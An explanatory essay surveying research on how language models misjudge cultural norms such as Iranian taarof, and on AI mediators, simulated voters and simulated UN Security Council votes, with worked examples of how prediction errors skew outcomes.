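In *We Politely Insist*, Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can follow the custom. They wrote 150 scenarios set in Iran, based on academic studies and etiquette guides, and had GPT-4 produce two variations of each. Five native Persian speakers reviewed all 450 scenarios.

Each scenario gives a place, two roles, some background and an opening remark, and the model replies in its role. In one, the model plays an employee whose boss gets up to pour coffee and offers some, and it is expected to decline at first. About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof. In the rest it would be out of place, as when an employee offers the CEO a traditional drink from the employee's own culture and a refusal could seem disrespectful.

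GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the written expectation, and it agreed with human judgments on 94% of a sample of 50. The five models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. Sadr and colleagues also gave 30 of the scenarios to 11 native speakers, 11 heritage speakers (people who typically learn a language from their family while growing up elsewhere) and 11 non-Iranians.

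| Who replied | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models, prompted in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as the non-Iranians, so a foreigner who asked a model in English would get roughly the answer another foreigner would give.

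With prompts in Persian, GPT-4o's accuracy where taarof was expected rose by 33.1 percentage points, and DeepSeek V3's rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. Llama 3 and Dorna gained only 11 to 13 points. The larger models evidently contained more information about taarof than their English answers reflected. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English prompts hardly changed their scores, which suggests that the country had little influence on their answers. Unfortunately, the people who most need advice about taarof often can't ask for it in Persian.

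The models were usually polite even when they made mistakes. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of its replies met expectations where taarof was called for. Typical failures were accepting help at once or thanking someone for a compliment without playing it down.

### A taxi fare taken literally

In one of the scenarios, a taxi driver says, "Be my guest this time," at the end of a ride. Suppose a visitor to Tehran asks an AI app how to respond, and the app suggests thanking the driver warmly. If the visitor does that and gets out without paying, the driver loses the fare and may well think the visitor rude.

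The advice is mistaken about what the driver wants because the app treated the remark as a real offer of a free ride. The driver was showing respect and expected the passenger to insist on paying.

Misreading taarof can also make a kind person seem aggressive. In another scenario, a host has offered chocolate several times to a guest who is full, and now says, "I won't take no for an answer." One non-Iranian participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" This participant thought the host was ignoring the guest's wishes, while an Iranian would probably think the host was being hospitable. The expected reply is to accept, even if the guest doesn't intend to eat the chocolate. A visitor who had learned only to refuse offers in Iran would therefore make a mistake here, even though that rule works in the taxi scenario.

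### Everyday norms in other countries

Taarof is unusually elaborate, but Eriksson and colleagues found a similar weakness in all four models they tested on everyday norms in 90 societies. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. They were also poor at identifying which societies find a given behaviour more acceptable, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33.

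The correlation varied widely by behaviour. For GPT-5, it was 0.62 for kissing but 0.12 for bargaining and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. If so, models may be least accurate about the ordinary courtesies that people rarely explain.

Accuracy by region depends on how one measures it:

| Measure, with the range over four models | West | Latin America | Asia | Africa |
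|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across situations within a society | 0.86–0.91 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.81–0.86 | 0.76–0.79 |
| Share of a society's distinctive norms recovered | 0.18–0.29 | 0.17–0.28 | 0.26–0.44 | 0.18–0.33 |

The models did best on the first measure in the West and Latin America and worst in Africa. But a model can score well on it with little local knowledge, because laughing is more acceptable at a party than at a funeral almost everywhere. The second measure covers only how a society differs from the world average, and a score of 1 would mean that the model reproduces those differences at full size. All four models did best on this measure in Asia, and the West had no advantage. So the models were better at predicting what Westerners find acceptable, but not at predicting how a Western society differs from the world average.

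A traveller might instead ask a local, who can also be wrong about the country as a whole. In the average society, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were closer to the mean ratings than 82% of respondents' own ratings were. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 46%. The comparison favours the models because respondents were giving their own opinions, not trying to estimate the average.

*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) tested models on conversational style in eight countries. Models chose among five replies, and a choice counted as correct if it fell within the range acceptable in that culture. Averaged over GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy was highest for the Netherlands (65%) and the United States (63%) and lowest for India (49%). The percentages are consistent with only 48 conversations per country, so smaller differences, such as Gemini's slightly higher accuracy for Nigeria than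 for the United States, may be due to chance.

### What happens when people follow the advice

No published experiment seems to have measured what happens when people follow AI advice in a real cross-cultural encounter. In the closest study, *Reheat Nachos for Dinner?*, Rudinger, Ki and colleagues (2026) asked 234 native speakers of Spanish, German or Chinese to write messages to an imaginary English-speaking friend using eight new slang terms. Some participants got help written by GPT-4.1, and native English speakers in the United States then rated the messages.

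An AI explanation of how people use the term improved the ratings on every measure, compared with no help. Rewriting an example in simpler English made participants more confident but did not reliably improve their messages. No type of help made them significantly better at judging whether someone else had used a term appropriately.

One failure closely resembles the taxi ride. To "reheat nachos" means to produce a lesser version of an earlier song or album, but the AI definition gave only the literal meaning. A participant who had read it had no way to notice the mistake, and told Jo about a pizza that seemed to have been through the oven twice. The raters gave the message between 1 and 1.5 points out of 10.

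Because Jo was imaginary, the study can't show whether a bad message would have harmed a friendship or whether a quick question would have cleared up the misunderstanding. Researchers could find out by adapting the experiment in *Overcoming Cultural Barriers in Negotiation*, which paired North American and East Asian participants. They could give AI advice to some pairs and compare their agreements with those of the other pairs.

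### Three errors in cross-cultural advice

Advice about another culture can go wrong in at least three ways, and each could happen in the taxi:

- Ignorance of the norm: the model doesn't know that Iranian drivers may offer a free ride out of politeness.
- Overgeneralisation: the model knows the custom and assumes that every Iranian follows it every time.
- A missed exception: the model overlooks signs that this particular driver means the offer.

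A model can miss an exception without overgeneralising about the population. It can estimate exactly what share of drivers make the offer only out of politeness and still misjudge one driver by ignoring what that driver has just said.

The taarof scores mostly measure ignorance, or at least a model's failure to use what it knows. Overgeneralisation is harder to detect because descriptions of a custom often state it as a rule. Cultural Atlas' *Iranian Culture*, an online etiquette guide, tells visitors to protest politely every time someone offers another serving. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) begins by stating that a Persian guest will refuse food twice and accept the third offer. But native speakers in the taarof study departed from the expected reply nearly a fifth of the time.

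A model's reply can also cite a norm that doesn't exist. When a woman offered to share her lunch with a co-worker, GPT-4o declined because Iranian custom supposedly discourages men and women from sharing food. Taarof does call for an initial refusal here, but not because of gender. A judge that checks only for a refusal could mark this reply correct, even though it would mislead a user about Iranians.

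Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, come closest to testing for missed exceptions. They gave models situations in which a local norm conflicts with someone's stated preference, such as waiting for an Indian host to begin eating when a guest would rather start while the food is hot. In some versions, the person on the receiving end preferred to ignore the norm, and in others both people did. The models had to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

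Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4-mini were more likely to drop the norm when the other person didn't want it. Mistral 7B almost always followed the norm, even when both people wanted to ignore it. On average, the models followed the norm more often in Asian and Middle Eastern settings than in Western and Latin American ones. An Iranian who says "please don't stand on ceremony" may therefore have less influence on the advice than a Canadian who says the same.

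Borah and colleagues also put some of the situations to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. People agreed with each other least about situations set in their own country, perhaps because they see more room for exceptions in customs they know well.

### Why learning a norm can encourage stereotyping

Suppose 70% of Iranian drivers who offer a free ride are only being polite and 30% mean it. A model that doesn't account for taarof advises every passenger to accept, and its advice is right 30% of the time. Once it accounts for the custom, it advises everyone to insist on paying, and its advice is right 70% of the time. The advice is more accurate on average, but all the errors now involve sincere drivers, whose offers the model previously interpreted correctly.

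Benchmarks can encourage this. Each taarof scenario has one expected reply, so the scores don't measure whether a model accounts for the fact that some Iranians would answer differently. A model that performed taarof perfectly where it is expected, but also always used it where it is out of place, would score about 70% overall, higher than the 56.2% scored by the best model in the study.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) observed a similar trade-off on the World Values Survey in *Alignment by Stereotyping*. They gave GPT-5.1 profiles of real respondents, including age, education and occupation, and compared its answers with each respondent's own. The profile raised the average correlation between the two sets of answers from 0.584 to 0.613. But in 80.8% of cases, the model's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers were, compared with a rate of about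 50% among real people.

This pull toward the group can be reasonable, because the group's typical answer is often the best guess when a model is given only someone's age and education. It becomes a mistake when the model has better evidence about the person and doesn't use it.

Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a simulated conversation about careers or investments, and the rate fell to 32.4%. The correlation fell too, to 0.539 for careers and 0.574 for investments, both lower than with no information about the person. The conversations made the answers less typical but not more accurate. A conversation about investments may reveal little about someone's religion or politics.

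Extra training on local text can also make a model more likely to agree with anything that sounds local. Sakhaeirad and colleagues asked models whether various behaviours fit Persian customs. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 63% of the correct descriptions and rejected 73% of the violations. Dorna2, a version of that model with more Persian training, accepted 91% of the correct descriptions but rejected only 30% of the violations. Its average accuracy on the two kinds of statement was about 60%, down from Llama's 68%.

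This doesn't always happen. In *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), training a Qwen model on Dutch instructions raised its score for detecting Dutch stereotypes from 0.208 to 0.310. Models in that study improved partly by getting better at recognising statements that are not established stereotypes.

Sadr and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on pairs of appropriate and inappropriate replies. On new scenarios where taarof was expected, its accuracy rose from 37.2% to 79.5%, close to that of native speakers. Accuracy where taarof was out of place also rose, from 63.0% to 70.4%, a gain of two correct replies out of 27. A model can apparently learn a custom without applying it in the wrong situations. The scenarios don't include Iranians who depart from taarof, so it is unknown whether the model would wrongly apply the custom to them.

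Advice can allow for such people by including a way to find out what they mean. The passenger in the taxi could offer to pay again, and a driver who was only being polite would probably take the money, while one who meant the offer would keep refusing. Some Iranians also reject the ritual at the outset to invite an honest answer, and a visitor should then take them at their word. But polite refusals can go on for several rounds, and the taarof test can't measure whether a model would stop insisting at the right point, because it covers only a single reply.

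## AI mediators between disputing groups

A mediator has to judge what two sides want, and a mistake about one side affects the outcome for both. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help people who disagree find common ground, makes these judgements explicitly by predicting how each participant would vote on every draft it writes.

### Choosing a statement by simulated election

The system takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure for groups of about five people:

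1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, 65 words on average, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements meant to express the group's common ground.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners, and the participants rank these themselves.
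6. The participants criticise the statement they ranked highest as a group, and the system uses their critiques to write and select revised versions in the same way.

The second model is called a personalised reward model. It gives each statement a score r that depends on what the participant wrote. DeepMind trained it on earlier participants' rankings, using a formula that turns the scores of two statements into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

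P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the probability is about 73%.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one by majority wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method gives priority to the larger majorities. Adding a near-copy of a statement doesn't split its support, which matters when one model writes all the candidate statements.

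### Results of the trial

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The human mediators were fellow participants with some training who could earn a bonus, so the machine had a modest lead over amateurs. In three other experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first version 64 to 68% of the time.

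The groups also became less divided. On average, one side's lead over the other on a question grew by about eight percentage points, but it didn't change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. People changed their own minds here, whereas in the comparison of Iraq and the United States only the simulated answers converged. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status.

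Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the group statements favoured the majority. They placed each text on a scale from agreement to disagreement and estimated how much the minority's opinions had influenced the group statement. The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in those revised after critiques, so the critiques gave the minority more than proportional influence.

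### Where unequal accuracy would enter

Every participant's predicted ranking counts equally in the simulated election, but the predictions may be more accurate for some participants than for others. Suppose three townspeople and two farmers from the water dispute use the machine. Statement A includes a written guarantee for the farmers, and statement B doesn't. Both farmers and one townsperson prefer A, so A should win three votes to two. If the reward model wrongly predicts that one farmer prefers B, B wins three to two, and the group may never see A.

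Repeating the election with new drafts might not help, since the model could make the same mistake about that farmer each time. The procedure also doesn't account for how certain each prediction is, so a 51% chance that a farmer prefers B counts as much as a 99% chance that a townsperson does.

In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) compare a poor prediction to a confusing ballot that some voters struggle to fill in. They argue that the reward model should be equally accurate for everyone and warn that it may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble expressing their views. They suggest using a voting rule that accounts for uncertainty, or asking a participant a clarifying question when the model's prediction is uncertain.

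The reward model has one advantage over the simulations in earlier sections, because it works from the participant's own words instead of an identity label. But 65 words omit much of what the participant thinks, so the model has to infer the rest from what it learned about earlier participants, among whom people over 65 were underrepresented.

The 2024 article doesn't report how accurately the model predicted the rankings of different demographic groups. Its fairness test compares the majority and minority on each question, but the same person can be in the majority on taxes and the minority on Brexit. The representative assembly is also weak evidence of equal accuracy, since a good average can hide a large error for a small group. In the follow-up, Tessler and colleagues call for targeted evaluations of subgroups.

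Other research gives reasons to run those evaluations. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that general-purpose reward models match the opinions of some religious groups less well than those of others. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 language models summarise large public deliberations, and the summaries systematically underrepresented minority viewpoints. Neither study tested the Habermas Machine, whose reward model was trained specifically for its task.

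### Votes predicted on citizens' behalf

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, October 2026) does report errors by group, though for a different kind of simulated election. Some researchers propose using AI to represent voters, for example by estimating the preferences of people who abstain. The study tested how accurately models could represent voters in the American presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The models predicted which major-party candidate each survey respondent had voted for, and the researchers compared the predictions with the votes that respondents reported.

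Each prompt gave the respondent's race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. Among 5,141 respondents in 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 84.8% of votes correctly, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B predicted 85.8%. Their estimates of the overall Democratic share were off by only 3.1 and 1.4 percentage points, respectively.

The errors varied more by race. Both models overstated the Democratic share among Native Americans by about 14 points, but were within one point for Black voters and within five for Hispanic voters. Claude understated the Democratic share among White voters by 4.1 points, and Llama overstated it among Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders by 7.8. The Native American figure is based on only 89 people, and the earlier surveys had too few Native American respondents to check it.

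The errors by gender are better established because the groups are far larger and the pattern recurred in all three elections. Claude understated the Democratic share among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points and overstated it among women, which made the gender gap about three times its real size. Llama also exaggerated the gap. Taking the majority of five answers from the same model didn't help, since Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of respondents.

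Qi and colleagues tried an obvious remedy on the 2020 data, removing the labels that cause stereotyping, and the effect depended on the label. The table shows the average error in a group's Democratic share, in percentage points, with the full profile and with one attribute left out. Each row averages over the groups that the attribute defines.

| Attribute left out | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.1 8B |
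|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 4.3 → 6.1 | 4.9 → 6.9 |
| Gender | 7.1 → 5.4 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Education | 4.8 → 2.1 | 3.5 → 3.4 |

Leaving out gender made the predictions fairer, but leaving out race made them less fair. Without race, Claude understated the Democratic share among Black voters by 18.5 points. Race strongly predicts how Americans vote, while gender predicts it much less than the models' answers imply.

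An instruction to be fair could also backfire. When the prompt told Claude not to underrepresent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community, its error for Native Americans in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points. The instruction implies that members of a community vote alike, and Claude was already exaggerating how similarly they vote.

These results don't apply directly to the Habermas Machine, because it has each participant's own opinion on the question. But the errors in the shares for each gender were mostly in the same direction, so adding more voters to such a simulated election wouldn't cancel them out.

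### Dividing a shrine and water

The effect of such an error on a settlement depends on the size of the error. Suppose groups X and Y dispute a shrine and a water supply. Each spreads 100 points over the two according to how much it values them. X gives the shrine 30 and the water 70, while Y gives the shrine 80 and the water 20. They can share either one, for example by dividing the days of access to the shrine or the litres of water. The mediator looks for the division that gives both groups the same number of points and makes that number as high as possible.

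With correct estimates, the mediator starts by giving each group what it values relatively more. X gets the water, worth 70 points, and Y gets the shrine, worth 80. To even this out, Y gives up a share s of the shrine:

70 + 30s = 80(1 − s), so s = 1/11

Each group ends up with about 72.7 points. Had they split everything in half, each would have had 50.

Now suppose the mediator estimates Y's values as 40 for the shrine and 60 for the water. Y still appears to care relatively more about the shrine than X does, so the mediator again starts by giving Y the shrine. But it now counts the shrine as only 40 points for Y, and compensates Y with a share t of the water:

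70(1 − t) = 40 + 60t, so t = 3/13

X gets 53.8 points, and the mediator believes that Y gets the same. By Y's real values, Y gets 80 + 20 × 3/13, or 84.6 points, so the mediator's error about Y benefits Y at the expense of X, whose values it judged correctly.

A larger error has the opposite effect. If the mediator estimates Y's values as 25 and 75, Y appears to care relatively more about the water than X does. The mediator therefore gives Y the water and X the shrine, then moves a share u of the water to X:

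30 + 70u = 75(1 − u), so u = 9/29

X gets 51.7 points. Y gets 20/29 of the water, which is really worth only 13.8 points to it.

| Mediator's estimate for Y (shrine, water) | X's points | Y's real points |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 20 (correct) | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| 40, 60 | 53.8 | 84.6 |
| 25, 75 | 51.7 | 13.8 |

The trade reverses when the mediator's estimate of how much Y values the shrine falls below 30, the value X places on it. Y gets about 86 points just above that threshold and about 14 just below it, so a tiny difference in the estimate can greatly change Y's outcome. If the mediator assumes that Y's values are identical to X's, it judges every outcome in that range equally fair as long as X gets 50 points.

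The numbers are invented, but the kind of error is plausible. In SimBench, specifying people's religious practice reduced accuracy more than specifying any other attribute. A model that misjudges devout people could easily misjudge what a shrine is worth to them. The example also assumes that both groups are willing to trade, but some believers would refuse to give up a shrine for any amount of water.

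Asking Y for its values may not solve the problem, because Y has a reason to lie. If Y claims to value the shrine at 40, it gets the 84.6 points shown in the second row. Real negotiators hide their priorities for similar reasons, so a mediator has to guess them.

### Experiments on AI-assisted negotiation

In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested an AI mediator designed to make it safer for negotiators to be honest. The mediator enters only after the two sides have made a deal. It interviews each side confidentially and proposes a revised deal, which takes effect only if both accept. A buyer who urgently needs a product would hide this while negotiating the price, because the seller could ask for more. Once the price is agreed, the buyer can reveal the urgency with less risk, and the mediator may find that the seller wants a quick sale too.

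The experiment paired Americans to negotiate the sale of a fictional web domain. With GPT-4.1 as the mediator, both sides accepted the revised deal in 65 of 75 pairs. Participants in mediated pairs rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in pairs without one.

An older computer tool did much worse. It proposed improvements based on preferences people had stated before negotiating, and Yang and Nyarko report that only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal ended up with a better one. People's preferences can shift during a negotiation, and the tool did not let them update theirs afterwards. Interviewing people at the end avoids this source of error.

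The high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the revised deals were good, because nobody scored what each deal was worth to either side. The pairs without a mediator also had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention of being interviewed. The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of 75 pairs and mostly added terms on matters such as payment and transfer dates, which are much easier to agree on than how to divide a shrine.

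In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash bargain over the same 12 second-hand items and homes in English and in Korean. The models reached a deal in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones. The buyers' opening offers were nearly the same in both languages, but the sellers then made larger concessions in Korean.

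The difference between the languages depended on the buyers' instructions. Buyers told to be cooperative made a deal 98.6% of the time in both languages, while buyers without such instructions did so 25.0% of the time in English and 73.6% in Korean. With Qwen3.7 Flash, the overall difference was smaller, at 13.9 percentage points, and may be due to chance.

This experiment suggests that people who let a model bargain for them could get different deals depending on the language they use. It doesn't show how Koreans negotiate, because the items, locations and dollar prices stayed American, and the translated instructions may have sounded milder or stronger than the originals.

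Neither experiment varied the counterpart's nationality, faith or party, so neither can show whether an AI mediator serves one side of such a divide worse. Researchers could test this by pairing people across a divide and privately assigning each person point values, as in the shrine example. They could then compare how many points each side loses when the mediator has to infer those values from an interview.

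### When the right to reject a proposal fails

However, people can turn down a bad proposal. Participants in the web domain experiment had a veto, and users of the Habermas Machine can criticise a statement they dislike. In the shrine dispute, a veto would prevent the worst outcome. If the groups would split everything in half without a deal, Y would get 50 points that way and so would reject an offer worth 13.8.

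But the veto doesn't protect X from the smaller error. X accepts 53.8 points because that is better than 50, and it can't know that a mediator with correct estimates would have offered 72.7. Similarly, users of the Habermas Machine can reject the statements they see but can't restore one that the simulated election eliminated.

The veto also protects a group less when its alternative to a deal is poor. If X already controls both the shrine and the water, Y may have almost nothing without a deal, so even 13.8 points would be an improvement. If a leader accepts for a whole group, members whose priorities differ from the leader's have no veto.

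People also have to use their right to correct what an AI says for them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and can join debates and submit opinions while the user is away. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points out an action that may misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site's own system, only 8 had ever revised one.

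The others may have been satisfied, but the agents did not always seem to capture what was distinctive about their users. Opinions that agents wrote from stored information were more alike (average similarity score 0.745) than those they wrote after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written from stored information began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues also found that agents with more stored information about their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

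In their 2026 follow-up on the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the model's predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes. This would help Y if the mediator estimated Y's values as 25 and 75. If the estimate were 40 and 60, Y would gain about 12 points from the error and have little reason to mention it, while X would lose about 19 and couldn't check what Y really wants.

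## Predicting votes in the UN Security Council

Governments on the United Nations Security Council vote in public, so researchers can compare a simulated vote with the real one. Predictions are harder to check in mediation, where negotiators hide their priorities and a mediator who misjudges what one side wants may never find out.

In *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto* (2026), Choi, Choi and colleagues had four models play the Council's five permanent members: the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. The models were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small from France and Qwen2.5 72B from China. Each prompt named a country, gave the text of a draft resolution and told the model to vote in favour, vote against or abstain, according to the country's interest.

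### Why the test uses only failed drafts

A resolution needs at least nine votes from the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members can veto it by voting against it. An adopted resolution therefore has no votes against it from permanent members. Choi and colleagues collected 515 adopted resolutions and 66 failed drafts from 2013 to 2024. They used only the failed drafts, because the adopted ones can't be used to test whether a model can predict when a country would vote against a resolution.

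Some of these drafts lacked the nine votes needed to pass, so a vote against wasn't always a veto. In October 2023, for example, a Russian draft on Gaza got only four votes in favour. France voted against 15 of the 66 drafts and Britain against 16, though neither used its veto in those years. An error about France therefore usually meant misjudging one of the Council's 15 votes, while an error about Russia or the United States could mean misjudging whether the draft would pass.

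### How the F1 score works

A model that always votes in favour would be right about France on 40 of the 66 drafts without knowing anything about France. Choi and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which checks each kind of vote separately. For votes against, precision (P) is the share of the model's votes against that match real ones, and recall (R) is the share of the real votes against that the model predicts:

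F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The United States voted against 27 of the drafts. If a model predicts ten American votes against and eight are correct, P is 0.80, R is 0.30 and F1 is 0.43. F1 is low despite the high precision because the model missed 19 votes against. The researchers then average the F1 scores for the three kinds of vote, giving more weight to the kinds the country cast more often.

A model that always votes in favour would still score above zero on this average. The first column of the table below shows that score, calculated from the real votes. All scores are multiplied by 100.

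### Results by country and model

| Country played | Always in favour | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33 | 60 | 54 | 44 | 48 |
| Britain | 35 | 43 | 41 | 51 | 50 |
| France | 46 | 49 | 49 | 56 | 52 |
| Russia | 32 | 41 | 72 | 44 | 60 |
| China | 33 | 28 | 50 | 38 | 59 |

The four models' average score was highest for Russia, at 54, and lowest for China, at 44. Their average for France was 52, only six points higher than always voting in favour would score. For China, GPT-4o mini scored lower than a model that always votes in favour.

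The next table shows the direction of the errors. Each cell gives votes in favour, then votes against, averaged over three runs and rounded. The remaining votes were abstentions.

| Country played | Real votes | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33, 27 | 49, 11 | 56, 8 | 57, 2 | 53, 3 |
| Britain | 34, 16 | 60, 2 | 63, 3 | 58, 0 | 61, 2 |
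| France | 40, 15 | 61, 2 | 64, 1 | 59, 0 | 62, 0 |
| Russia | 32, 32 | 3, 63 | 32, 29 | 9, 19 | 37, 13 |
| China | 33, 12 | 7, 46 | 48, 8 | 29, 0 | 43, 1 |

Every model had the three Western countries vote in favour far more often than they really did. Only two models showed a negative bias toward Russia in the simulated votes, although Choi and colleagues describe the bias as general. GPT-4o mini had Russia oppose almost everything, and Mistral Small had it abstain 38 times, when it really abstained twice. Llama 3.3 came close to Russia's real totals, and Qwen2.5 made Russia more supportive than it was.

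One possible reason for the extra Western support is that models tend to vote for drafts by default. In *UNSC-Bench* (Nangia, Gokrani and Lazzaroni, 2026), newer models that were not assigned a country voted in favour 70 to 99% of the time. When assigned a Western country, the older models may have voted much as they would have without a role.

### Opinions of a country and simulations of it

Choi and colleagues also asked the models which of two permanent members was more irresponsible, both in general and in ten of the Council's functions, such as investigating disputes. Ranked by how often each model chose them, Russia was among the two most irresponsible members in 43 of the 44 combinations of model and question, and the United States in 32. Yet all four models overestimated US support for the drafts. Qwen2.5's direct answers were critical of China, but it predicted 43 Chinese votes in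 favour when there were actually 33.

Llama 3.3 often called Russia irresponsible but predicted its votes better than any other model. GPT-4o mini declined more often than the other models to choose between two countries, but its simulated Russia was the most distorted.

In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (October 2026), Choi, Choi and Jang falsely told models that a single veto had blocked a resolution the Council had adopted, and asked which country had cast the veto. Mistral Small blamed Russia about 89% of the time. GPT-4o mini blamed the United States about 60% of the time, even though its simulated Russia voted against drafts far more often than its simulated United States.

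The follow-up treats such concentrated blame as bias, since nobody had vetoed these resolutions. But naming Russia every time could be a sensible guess. A model that must name one country will tend to always name the most likely one, just as a best guess about each voter exaggerates the difference between parties. Russia and the Soviet Union cast 106 of the 265 vetoes in Nangia and colleagues' collection, more than any other country.

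### What each error costs a diplomat

In the experiment, GPT-4o mini predicted that Russia would oppose at least 29 of the 32 drafts that Russia supported. One was a December 2023 draft demanding a humanitarian ceasefire in Gaza. Playing Russia, the model voted against it, partly because the text could seem biased against Israel. A diplomat who trusted this prediction might have abandoned the draft, or weakened its demands to win over a government that already supported it.

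Models can also predict too few vetoes. Mistral Small missed at least 25 of the 27 American votes against draft resolutions. A diplomat who relied on it could bring a draft to a vote expecting American support, without having negotiated with the United States, and see it blocked.

The diplomat would discover this second error at the vote, but the first can go unnoticed. If the diplomat abandons the draft, nobody learns that Russia would have supported it. If the diplomat weakens the draft and it passes, the concession may seem to have worked.

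Using only failed drafts makes the first error harder to measure. A model that predicted a Russian veto every time would be right that all 66 drafts failed, although often for the wrong reason. The other 515 of the 581 texts in the collection passed. Running the same simulation on them would show how often a model predicts a veto when no permanent member cast one.

### Learning from past votes

Choi and colleagues tried to improve the simulations by combining retrieval with self-review. A program finds two earlier draft resolutions on a similar subject, one adopted and one that failed. The model predicts how the country it is simulating voted on each, then receives the real vote and any speech in which the country's representative explained it. It writes reviews of its mistakes and uses them when it votes on the new draft.

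Adding retrieved facts to the prompts raised GPT-4o mini's average score over the five countries from 44 to 55, and its score for Russia from 41 to 59. Even then, it was only about as accurate as Qwen2.5 without the facts. The average fell slightly for the other three models, and Llama 3.3's score for Russia dropped from 72 to 54. Choi and colleagues suggest that Mistral Small and Qwen2.5 struggled with the longer prompts. Retrieved facts had improved simulations of national values more consistently.

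The method also reduced bias without always improving accuracy. GPT-4o mini's simulated United States went from 49 votes in favour and 11 against to 37 in favour and 25 against, close to the real 33 and 27, though its F1 score fell from 60 to 59. The model now cast about the right number of American votes against, but often on the wrong drafts, so the better totals are little use to a diplomat who needs to predict the vote on a particular draft.

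The October follow-up has a similar weakness. Its bias score adds a point when a model predicts a vote in favour but the country voted against, subtracts a point for the reverse, and counts half a point for errors involving abstentions. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, so a model could get every Russian vote wrong and score zero.

### Memorised votes, few drafts and older models

The real votes are public, most probably predate the end of the models' training data, and the prompts included each draft's UN document number. GPT-4o mini can't have been recalling Russia's record when it cast Russia's vote against 63 drafts, but memory may have contributed to higher scores, such as Llama 3.3's. Testing each model only on drafts voted on after its training would separate prediction from recall.

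The sample is also only 66 drafts, so the accuracy of a model that is right half the time has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The three runs don't reduce this, because they use the same drafts. The difference between the F1 scores of 49 and 56 for France could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 41 and 72 for Russia is probably too large for that.

The four main models date from 2024 and early 2025. Choi and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. It scored between 59 and 73 for the five countries and came close to the real totals for the United States. But OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, voted for nearly every draft when it played France.

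Nangia and colleagues tested 26 newer models on 469 draft resolutions from 1947 to 2025, of which 258 had passed. They used an F1 score that gives equal weight to each kind of vote, so their results aren't comparable with the scores above. GPT-5 was well ahead of the rest, with 0.79 for Russia, 0.77 for the United States, 0.75 for Britain, 0.68 for China and 0.57 for France. It also predicted China's votes better than every Chinese model did, so a model's country of origin gave it no obvious advantage.

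On average, Russia was again the easiest country to simulate, and France was the hardest. Nangia and colleagues link this to how often each country voted no. Russia did so 106 times in their data and France only 17, so a model has to identify rare exceptions to score well on France. Here, the shortage of French no votes explains the gap better than cultural distance from the training data does.

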